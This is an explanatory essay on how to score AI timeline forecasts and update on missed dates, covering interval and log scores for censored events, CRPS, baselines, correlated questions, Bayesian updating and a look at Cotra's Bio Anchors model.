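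Respondents to one question gave 90% ranges for the share of other participants that the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest in 2027. Carlini (2025) noticed that at most half of these ranges can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be, because so many are narrow and they don't overlap enough. If the ranges were well calibrated, about 90% of them would contain the answer on average, so we can tell that the respondents were overconfident without waiting for 2027.

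Some respondents were probably wrong on the day they answered, because their ranges ended below 50% and Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 model could already have beaten half the field in some contests. On another question, a few people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among people who thought AI was a fad.

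Experts did better in at least one survey. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that by 2023 their 90% ranges had failed only once. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not. But a range that runs to 2030 can't be shown to be too early until 2030 has passed, so some of the ranges had not been fully tested. The ranges also seem to combine the whole panel's answers, which tends to cancel out some individual overconfidence.

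Counting how many ranges contain the answer isn't enough to score them, because anyone could get 100% on the contest question by answering "0 to 100". Gneiting and Raftery recommend an *interval score*, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the answer falls outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the range missed. Suppose the best AI beats 99% of the field:

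- "0 to 100" scores 100.
- "80 to 100" scores 20, the best of the three.
- "40 to 70" scores 30 for its width plus 20 × 29 for missing by 29 points, or 610.

The multiplier is 20 because a 90% range should leave a 5% chance on each side. Raising the top of the range by one point adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes 20 from the penalty for missing if the answer lies above the new top. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such an answer is more than 5%, so a forecaster does best by stopping where the chance is exactly 5%.

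### Scoring a date before the event has happened

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is harder to score, because it usually covers decades and AGI hasn't arrived yet. Waiting until it does would make the forecast useless as a guide in the meantime. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that these patients survived to the end of the study, but not how much longer they will live. They call such data *right-censored*, and their methods also work for AI timelines.

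Take two forecasters. A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2028. B gives it 5% and 2%. Suppose that 2027 ends without AGI. The probability each forecaster gave to this outcome is their *survival probability* for the end of 2027, which is 1 minus the probability of arrival by then. It is 50% for A and 95% for B, so their log scores are:

- A: ln 0.50 = −0.69
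- B: ln 0.95 = −0.05

B is ahead, by 0.64. Now suppose that AGI arrives in 2028. A gave that year 20% and B gave it 2%, so the scores become:

- A: ln 0.20 = −1.61
- B: ln 0.02 = −3.91

A is now ahead, by 2.30. The ranking has reversed, although neither forecaster changed a single number.

To see where the new scores come from, we need the *hazard*, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. A had 50% of their probability left at the end of 2027, and 20 points of it were on 2028, so A's hazard for 2028 is 0.20/0.50 = 40%. B's is 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. The probability of arrival in 2028 is the chance of getting through 2027 without AGI, multiplied by the hazard for 2028:

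0.20 = 0.50 × 0.40

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

ln 0.20 = ln 0.50 + ln 0.40, or −1.61 = −0.69 − 0.92

The log score adds up year by year. Each year without AGI adds ln(1 − hazard), and the year it arrives adds ln(hazard). A's −0.69 for 2027 stays in its total, but it is a much smaller penalty than the −3.86 B receives in 2028 for putting that year's hazard at 2.1%.

Here are the scores for some other outcomes. The last row assumes that A and B each spread their remaining probability evenly over the 30 years from 2029 to 2058.

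| Outcome | A's log score | B's log score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | −0.69 | −3.00 | A |
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | −0.69 | −0.05 | B |
| AGI arrives in 2028 | −1.61 | −3.91 | A |
| No AGI by the end of 2028 | −1.20 | −0.07 | B |
| AGI arrives in 2040 | −4.61 | −3.47 | B |

B leads in every row where AGI hasn't arrived. Even if A's probabilities were exactly right, B would be ahead at the end of 2027 half the time. B's leads are small because A gave a substantial probability to AGI not arriving by the end of 2027, whereas B gave an early arrival a very low probability.

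B's lead of 0.64 means that B gave the events so far 1.9 times as much probability as A did. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, the standard measure of how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. How far anyone should revise their belief in either model also depends on how plausible each was beforehand.

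Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that this way of scoring pending events is proper. Their proof assumes that the date on which scoring stops is independent of when the event would happen, given what was already known. Adding up the scores only when a well-known predicted date has just passed violates this assumption, and always evaluates the forecasters who predicted early dates when their scores are worst. Fixing the scoring dates in advance avoids this.

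A government pause on AI development could break the rule in a way that is harder to avoid. If we scored everyone only up to the day the pause began, as a study does with a patient who leaves, B would look better than B deserved. Governments would be most likely to impose a pause when AGI looked close, so the pause would remove exactly the cases in which A was about to be proved right.

Under any scoring method, a score at the end of 2027 covers only the part of a forecast up to that date. Two people whose forecasts match until then will get identical scores, even if one expects AGI in 2029 and the other in 2090.

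### Credit for being close

The log score depends only on the probability given to the year in which the event happened. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028, and two forecasters had each given that year 1%. The first had put the remaining 99% on 2029, and the second had put it on 2060. Both score ln 0.01 = −4.61, even though the first was off by one year and the second by 32.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) takes into account how far the predicted dates are from the actual date. We turn the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event will have happened by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and so on, and add up the Brier scores. With exact dates in place of years, the sum becomes an integral. The result is in years, and lower is better. The forecaster who favoured 2029 scores about 1 year, and the one who favoured 2060 scores about 31.

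For a bare date, the CRPS is the size of the error. If AGI arrives in 2030, Benaich's "AGI 2027." scores 3 years, while the invented forecast from earlier, which had its mode in 2028, its median in 2030 and a long tail, scores about 1.2 years. The questions for 2027 to 2029 contribute 0.10² + 0.30² + 0.45² = 0.30 to that score, and those from 2030 onwards contribute 0.45² + 0.37² + 0.30² + ... = 0.89. The CRPS therefore lets us compare people who give a single year with people who give a whole distribution.

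It would also be a fairer measure of much of the State of AI Report's record because its misses, the team found, had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023 the report predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It graded this prediction a miss in 2024, but says that later events made the grade out of date.

For pending events the sum has to stop somewhere, but Rindt and colleagues showed that the obvious stopping rule is not proper. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) had proposed a version of it in *Countdown Regression* for predicting when patients will die, and believed it was proper. If the patient has died, we add up the whole series of questions, including those about dates still in the future. If not, we count only the questions up to the present.

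Suppose AGI forecasts will be scored at the end of 2030, and a forecaster gives a 40% chance of arrival after that. If AGI arrives in 2029, this 40% worsens their score, because the sum continues through the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the 40% helps only by keeping the earlier probabilities low. The forecaster could therefore move all of it to the last moment of 2030, claiming that AGI was certain to arrive by then. Their score would be better if AGI arrived before that moment, and no worse if it hadn't arrived by the end of the year. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, a false forecast scored 1.65 and the true one 3.88, where lower is better.

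Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, fix the problem by stopping the sum at the scoring date, whether or not the event has happened. For A and B, we start the sum with the question about the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, A scores 0.50² = 0.25 and B scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If it arrives in 2028 and we score at the end of that year, we add 0.30² for A, who gave a 70% chance of arrival by then, and 0.93² for B, who gave 7%. The totals are 0.34 and 0.87, so A overtakes B here as well.

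### Comparison with a simple rule

Even a proper score means little by itself, because some questions are easier than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores can be compared directly only if both answered the same questions. Counting partly correct predictions as half, the State of AI Report's hit rate was 75% for its 2019 predictions and 45% for its 2025 predictions. This doesn't show that the team got worse, because the questions were different and there were only six in 2019.

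One solution is to compare a forecaster with a simple rule that anyone could have followed. For scores where zero is perfect, *skill* is:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Brier's ten rain forecasts averaged 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Measured against that baseline, the forecasts had a skill score of about 0.55. As Brier noted, nobody knows the share of rainy days in advance, so the baseline has to come from past records.

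The choice of baseline can change how much skill a forecast appears to have. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, made one to three months ahead. Their average CRPS was 0.138 degrees. A baseline that predicted the whole period's spread of temperatures every year scored 0.22, which gives the forecasts a skill of more than a third. But Europe was warming, so a baseline that started from the previous summer's temperature did better. It scored 0.18, which reduces the forecasts' skill to less than a quarter.

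The choice of baseline matters even more for AI than for the climate, because AI has been changing much faster. "No change" is a strong baseline for slow-moving quantities such as the unemployment rate, where Carlini thought it a good guess, but a very weak one for benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark score rose from 25% to 40% last year, a forecaster predicts 60% for this year, and the result is 70%. The forecaster is off by 10 points and "no change" is off by 30, so the forecaster's skill relative to "no change" is 67%. A straight-line trend would have given 55%, which is off by 15 points, so the forecaster's skill relative to the trend is only 33%.

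Scorers should also choose the type of trend before they see the result. If AI's time horizon rose from one hour to two last year, a straight line gives three hours for next year and steady doubling gives four. A scorer who chose between them afterward could make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who considers every outcome equally likely, a benchmark Metaculus says is quite easy to beat. Its Peer score compares the forecaster with everyone else who forecast the same question, which corrects for the question's difficulty. But a forecaster can earn a good Peer score by being slightly less wrong than a crowd that was badly wrong.

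Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the experts' forecasts with slower and faster versions of the same forecasts, a baseline that suits predicted dates particularly well. The median answers on narrow milestones in Grace's survey had a Brier score of 0.19 for what had happened by early 2023. If the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, the score would have been 0.26, and if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, it would have been 0.27, both clearly worse. So the experts had the overall pace about right on those milestones, which a comparison with "no change" couldn't have shown.

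### Many questions, few tests

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting AGI dates. Forecasters are usually scored instead on many short-range questions about things such as benchmarks and revenue. But if one underlying pace of progress drives most of the answers, these questions provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten benchmark milestones a 20% chance of happening in the same year, and all ten happened. If the milestones were independent, the chance of this would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, and we could be sure the forecasts were bad. But if all ten depended entirely on whether AI progressed quickly that year, which the forecaster considered 20% likely, the chance of all ten happening would be 20%, and the forecaster may just have been unlucky.

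Real questions fall somewhere in between. If every pair of n questions has the same correlation r, their average is as informative as that of a smaller number of independent questions:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the effective number of independent questions is 3.1. With 300 questions it is 3.3, and adding more can never raise it above 1/r, where r is the correlation. The true correlation between AI questions is hard to estimate because that would take many separate years of results, but it is plausibly well above zero for benchmarks that the same few companies are trying to beat with the same few models.

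This applies to errors in both directions. Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated recent progress, based on many forecasts that all cover the same 18 months. This is strong evidence that progress in those months was faster than people expected, but weaker evidence that the same people will underestimate progress over the next 18.

Grouping similar predictions before averaging them prevents a topic from dominating the result just because a scenario contains many predictions about it. When Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality was moving compared with *AI 2027*, they averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, which they considered a worse indicator.

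It also helps to ask about things on which the forecasters disagree. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Many of the questions were about benchmarks, and people can agree on what the scores will be while disagreeing about how much they matter. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ largely on whether rising benchmark scores show that AI is getting close to doing people's jobs. More benchmark questions would do little to settle that, because scores could rise quickly while AI takes over little paid work. It would help more to ask how much paid work AI takes over each year.

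## How much should a missed date change anyone's mind?

A score records how well a forecast has done so far, but we also want to know what to believe next. The standard method is *Bayesian updating*, which revises the probability of each possibility according to how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. After a missed date, we can use it first to revise the probabilities of the forecast's remaining dates and then to revise our trust in the model behind the forecast.

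### Removing the years that have passed

Take the invented forecast from earlier, which had its mode in 2028 and its median in 2030. Suppose 2027 and 2028 both end without the milestone. The forecaster had put 30% on those two years and 70% on later ones. The later years must now add up to 100%, so we divide each of them by 0.70:

| Year of arrival | Chance at the start of 2027 | Chance at the start of 2029 |
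|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 30% | 0% |
| 2029 | 15% | 21% |
| 2030 | 10% | 14% |
| 2031 | 8% | 11% |
| 2032 | 7% | 10% |
| 2033–2042 | 20% | 29% |
| 2043–2062 | 10% | 14% |

The probability of every remaining year grows by the same factor, so a year that was twice as likely as another still is. The year 2029 gains about 6 points, more than any other single year, but nearly 13 of the 30 redistributed points go to the three decades after 2032. The median moves from 2030 to 2032, which used to be the 65th percentile. In general, if r% of the probability has passed, the new median is the date that used to be the (50 + r/2)th percentile.

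The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 has fallen from 55% to 36%, but the chance within the next 12 months has risen from 10% at the start of 2027 to 21% at the start of 2029. So a forecaster can push their timeline back and still have more reason than before to prepare for the coming year.

Ord, writing for Forethought, divided Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution into US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends in January 2029 without transformative AI, dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.72 gives 49%, 18% and 33%. Kokotajlo would then put nearly even odds on transformative AI arriving in the next four years, after an outcome he had considered 72% likely.

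This arithmetic assumes the forecaster learns only that the milestone hasn't arrived. In practice, they also see new models, benchmark results and company revenues, which often matter more than the missed date.

### Comparing two models

Removing past years takes the forecaster's model for granted. To find out how far a miss should reduce our trust in the model, we have to compare it with another one. Take forecasters A and B again. A gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, while B gave it 5% and 2%. Suppose we start out finding their models equally plausible, so that each has a weight of 50%. The rule for updating is:

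New odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability A gave to what happened, divided by the probability B gave to it. If 2027 ends without AGI, this is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53. The odds on A fall from 1 to 0.53, and A's weight falls from 50% to about 34% (0.53/1.53).

If AGI then arrives in 2028, the Bayes factor for the whole period is 0.20/0.02, or 10, and A's weight rises to about 91% (10/11).

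How much a quiet 2027 costs A depends on how much probability A had put on arrival by then. Here B's figure stays at 5%:

| A's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Bayes factor after a quiet 2027 | A's weight, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

A miss generally counts against a model only to the extent that the model gave that date a higher probability than its rivals did. If models A and B had both put an 80% chance on transformative AI arriving in 2027 and it didn't, both would score poorly, but we would have no reason to prefer either. The miss would instead favor a third model that had given 2027 a low probability.

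How much someone should end up trusting a model also depends on their starting weights. Someone who put 90% weight on A's model would lower it to 83% after a quiet 2027, and someone who started at 10% would go down to about 6%. Both could update correctly and still disagree.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 shows why this is hard to apply to public statements. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but pointed out that Anthropic had never made its probability clear. If Anthropic's "we expect" meant 80%, a miss would cut the weight of its model from 50% to 17% against a rival like B. If "could emerge" meant 20%, the weight would fall only to 46%.

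Amodei also gave a date that would count much more against his model if missed. Forethought reports that in February 2025 he called AI with the abilities of a country of highly intelligent people possible by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Kent's table puts "almost certainly" at about 93%. If 2030 ends without such AI, and the chance of it by then was 30% under a rival model, the Bayes factor is 0.07/0.70, or 0.10. That would lower the weight of Amodei's model from 50% to 9%.

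### When a date keeps receding

A forecaster who always puts AGI the same number of years away may still be reasoning correctly. Suppose they give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year in which it hasn't arrived before. The chance that it hasn't arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half when n is about 6.6, so their median forecast is 6.6 years away. If ten years pass without AGI, the chance for each coming year is still 10%, and the median is still 6.6 years away. They had given a 35% chance to ten years passing without AGI, so that outcome isn't surprising.

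Whether the expected wait shrinks or grows depends on the tail of the distribution. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, the probability of very late dates drops off quickly. In a *heavy-tailed* one it drops off slowly. Take three forecasters who all start with a median ten years ahead:

- The first uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, which has a thin tail.
- The second gives AGI the same chance every year.
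- The third puts the chance of still waiting after t years at 10/(10 + t), which has a heavy tail.

When the median passes, half the probability has gone, so the new median is the old 75th percentile.

| Forecaster | First median | Further wait if it passes | Further wait if the second median passes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 10 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Same chance every year | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
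| Heavy tail | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |

A forecast can have a heavy tail simply because the forecaster is unsure how hard AGI is. Suppose they think the yearly chance of AGI is either 10% or 2%, and find both equally likely. Their median is then about 14 years away. Each year without AGI is evidence that it is harder than they had thought, so after ten such years the probability they give the 10% figure falls from 50% to 30%, and their median is about a further 20 years away.

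There are also practical reasons to expect a long tail. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives one in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). The AI industry has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other industries, and on current trends it will have little left to take by about 2032. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress will probably slow down, so forecasters would be justified in moving their median back by much more than a year or two. They might also become less certain. AI Futures Project, replying to a reader, said slower progress would likely have this effect because the same probability would be spread over more years in the right tail.

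We can judge a forecaster whose date has slipped by removing the years that have passed from their old distribution and comparing the result with their new forecast. If the two roughly match, the original forecast already allowed for the slip. A forecaster with the bell curve who announces another ten-year wait has abandoned the old distribution, and should be able to explain what evidence changed their mind.

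### Updates that people can predict

Before 2027 begins, someone who trusts A and B equally can already work out what they will think when it ends. They give AGI a 27.5% chance of arriving by then, the average of A's 50% and B's 5%. If it arrives, their weight on A will rise to 91%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 34%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is:

0.275 × 0.91 + 0.725 × 0.34 = 0.50

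This average equals their present weight on A, as it must. If it were lower, they would already have reason to trust A less. The rule that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities is called *conservation of expected evidence*.

This rule doesn't stop you from predicting which way you will update, though people sometimes think it does. Carlsmith (2023) explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to read the result in a newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence is about to rise. You can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. In the same way, the person who trusts A and B equally should be 72.5% confident that they will trust A less in a year.

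You can even expect to update towards something you think is false. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will tell you so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If you pass no sign, which is 80% likely, you will know there is a waterfall and your estimate will rise to 10%, but you will still expect to survive.

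The rule limits how far you can expect to move. If you gave more than a 1/x chance to your probability ever rising x-fold, the average of your future probabilities would be higher than your present one. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2028 should therefore be at least 75% sure that they will never put it at 20% or more. If they think they will probably reach 20% once the next big model comes out, their 5% is too low.

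Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the dangerous kind of AI existing by then at 65%. Together, these implied he would on average be about 92% sure that things would turn out fine if he faced such machines. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He warns, though, against using the rule to defend an old number. If the number was badly thought out, it's better to admit the mistake and move to the right one at once.

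### How much changing of mind is too much?

A forecaster whose odds keep swinging back and forth may be overreacting to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to test this without knowing what the right odds were. It uses two quantities:

- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

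They proved that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If someone's probability goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

By conservation of expected evidence, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Over many forecasts, people who keep changing their minds without becoming surer will show more movement than this allows.

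Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone waiting to see whether two fair coins will both land heads. The person's forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

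Now suppose someone's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 goes from 40% to 55%, then to 30%, then to 50%. The movement is 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.125, but the uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25, so this person is no surer after three revisions than before.

But one path like this proves little. In the coin example, a perfectly rational person will half the time have more movement than the average. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a Bayesian who starts at 50% and follows a question until it resolves has at most a 5% chance of movement above about 2.07, though their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. A 20-point swing adds 0.04, so someone who made one every three months would need about eight years to reach even 1.31.

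Too little movement is even harder to detect from a single series of forecasts, because a rational forecaster may also move very little. If AGI has a small, steady chance of arriving each day before 2030 and doesn't arrive, a rational forecaster's probability that it arrives before then will fall in tiny steps, and the squares of those steps will add up to almost nothing.

The test also needs probabilities, but most published timelines are median years. A two-year shift in the median could be a large or small change of mind. It corresponds to about 20 points of probability for a forecaster who puts 10% on each year around the median, but only about 4 points for one who puts 2% on each. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of best estimates has no similar limit unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was.

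With many forecasts, the test does detect excess movement. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. People who revised their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets.

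### Timelines from 2023 to 2026

Published AGI timelines have changed direction twice since 2023. They were getting shorter at first. Forethought reports that AI researchers' timelines shrank by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023, and that within five years Metaculus's expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. Then, during 2025, the Metaculus forecast moved later, from July 2031 to November 2033, according to Wiblin. In early 2026 most timelines began to shorten again.

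The median forecast date for AGI slipped by 28 months in 2025, and the passing of a year without AGI explains little of that. Even if forecasters had assumed the same chance of AGI every year, the median would have slipped by only 12 months. Forecasters who thought AGI was very unlikely to arrive in 2025 should have moved their dates by less than that, so most of the change must have come from other evidence or from overreaction.

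In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained that he had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer. Progress was faster than its historical rate, but not that fast, so he lowered his odds of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

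These numbers are consistent. If he had only cut the early scenarios to 15% and scaled up everything later in proportion, his figure for 2033 would have been 43%. His actual figure was slightly higher, and he did see one reason for optimism about 2033: what happened in 2025 had made him more confident that the fast trend in time horizons would last.

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Epoch AI argued that forecasters as a whole shouldn't update much after overshooting in its survey on 2025. But those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so they had more reason to update.

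Other evidence from 2025 was weaker than it seemed. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came from giving them more time to think, and that companies couldn't afford to keep increasing that time. He largely withdrew the argument six months later in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), after a new analysis found that as tasks got longer, the cost of using AI to complete them stayed at around 3% of the cost of using a person.

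The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of progress, also gave little reason for pessimism. It combines about 40 benchmarks, and from September 2024 through the end of 2025 it rose two to three times faster than before. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on trend, although the public saw it as a flop. Lengthening a timeline because of one disappointing launch looks like the overreaction to weak evidence that Augenblick and colleagues describe.

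The evidence behind the reversal was stronger. Coding agents became good enough for programmers to let them work on large projects unsupervised, and their revenue grew very quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which brought the group's dates forward by about a year and a half, also cited time horizons that were doubling about every four months. Greenblatt had expected them to double about every five and a half months (170 days).

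By July Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year, based on comparing each development with what he had expected. Useful agents had arrived about a year early, which counted towards an earlier date. Time horizons had impressed many people but had grown as fast as he expected, so they didn't change his estimate. AI was still bad at messy work such as running a shop, which counted towards a later date.

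He may still have moved too little. He treated OpenAI's solution of a famous geometry problem in May as ambiguous, and said the renaissance in AI mathematics he once expected hadn't happened yet. By October, the wave of solved problems that Todd described had arrived. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, had written in March that progress was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021, which means they gave progress at least that fast about a 10% chance. If a rival model had given it a 50% chance, the odds favoring that model over Christiano's old one should have risen about fivefold.

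The movement test can't show how much of the change in forecasts was noise. Few forecasters published probabilities for a fixed date throughout the period, and those who did were reacting to the same releases, so a hundred of their forecast histories would provide only about as much evidence as a few independent ones. The reasons they gave are more informative. Most of the shifts in both directions seem to have been responses to real evidence, but the case for longer timelines in 2025 relied more on weak signals than the case for shorter ones in 2026.

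## How can a wrong date be told from a wrong model?

A quiet 2027 would lower our trust in forecaster A's model, but that calculation treats the model as a single unit. Forecasters usually respond to a miss by saying that their reasoning was sound but one number was wrong, or that an event such as a war caused a delay. Sometimes they are right, and to find out we have to examine the model's parts separately.

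### The parts of a timeline model

A model that produces a date for transformative AI usually has five parts:

- The *causal mechanism* is the account of what brings the milestone about, such as "AI will match people once developers can afford enough computing power".
- The *parameter values* are the numbers that go into it, such as how quickly chips get cheaper.
- The *outside conditions* are assumptions about the rest of the world, such as no war over Taiwan and no government pause.
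- The *definition of the endpoint* fixes what counts as arrival.
- The *final judgement* is the step from the model's output to the date the forecaster announces, which may be quite different.

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction always takes other assumptions. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all of our beliefs in 1951, and philosophers now call it the *Duhem-Quine thesis*. The same applies to a timeline on which AGI arrives by the end of 2027 if the mechanism, parameters, conditions, endpoint and judgement are all right. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't work out which by logic alone.

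Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's theory of gravity. By the 1840s they knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Mercury was straying too, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, because this time Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

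Logic alone can't identify which part of a forecast made it miss, but probabilities can show how likely each part is to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of the mechanism and 60% sure of the parameters, and the date will come true if both are right and not otherwise. If the two are independent, the chance of a miss is 52% (1 − 0.8 × 0.6). After a miss, confidence in the mechanism should fall to 62% (0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.52) and confidence in the parameters to 23% (0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.52). The part the forecaster was less sure of beforehand is more likely to be wrong. Recording these doubts in advance therefore matters a lot, because after a miss the forecaster may be tempted to remember having doubted whichever part is easiest to give up.

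### Biological Anchors

The best-documented case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, better known as Bio Anchors, whose median date for transformative AI now looks far too late. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put that date at around 2050. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Such AI hasn't arrived, but we can already check many of the forecast's inputs.

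Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI had used roughly 10²³ of them to train GPT-3, the leading model of the time. Nobody knew how many more a transformative model would need, so Cotra took six guesses from biology. She also estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce each requirement, and by how much in total:

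| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms (median) | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
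| Brain-like network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| What all animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The *horizon* here is how far ahead the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and a wide spread, then combined them into one distribution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that this distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

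She then estimated how much developers would spend on their largest training run and how much computation a dollar would buy. Multiplying these by the gains from better algorithms gives *effective compute*:

Effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of the probability distribution over compute requirements that lies below the effective compute available by then.

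A simplified version of the model shows which inputs matter. Suppose transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, that takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, and the date is 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 12 years and the date is 2032. (Cotra's date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to hit a ceiling.) A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than two years in the slow case and about one year in the fast case. So critics of the anchors used to estimate that requirement, which did look strange, were mostly criticizing something that had little effect on the date.

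Forecasters' answers can also differ from what a model gives when it uses their own estimates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament into Cotra's model, which gave a chance of about 35% of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, their forecasts of chip prices won't explain much about why that answer was so low. They must have either rejected the model or never worked out what their own numbers implied.

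### The report card

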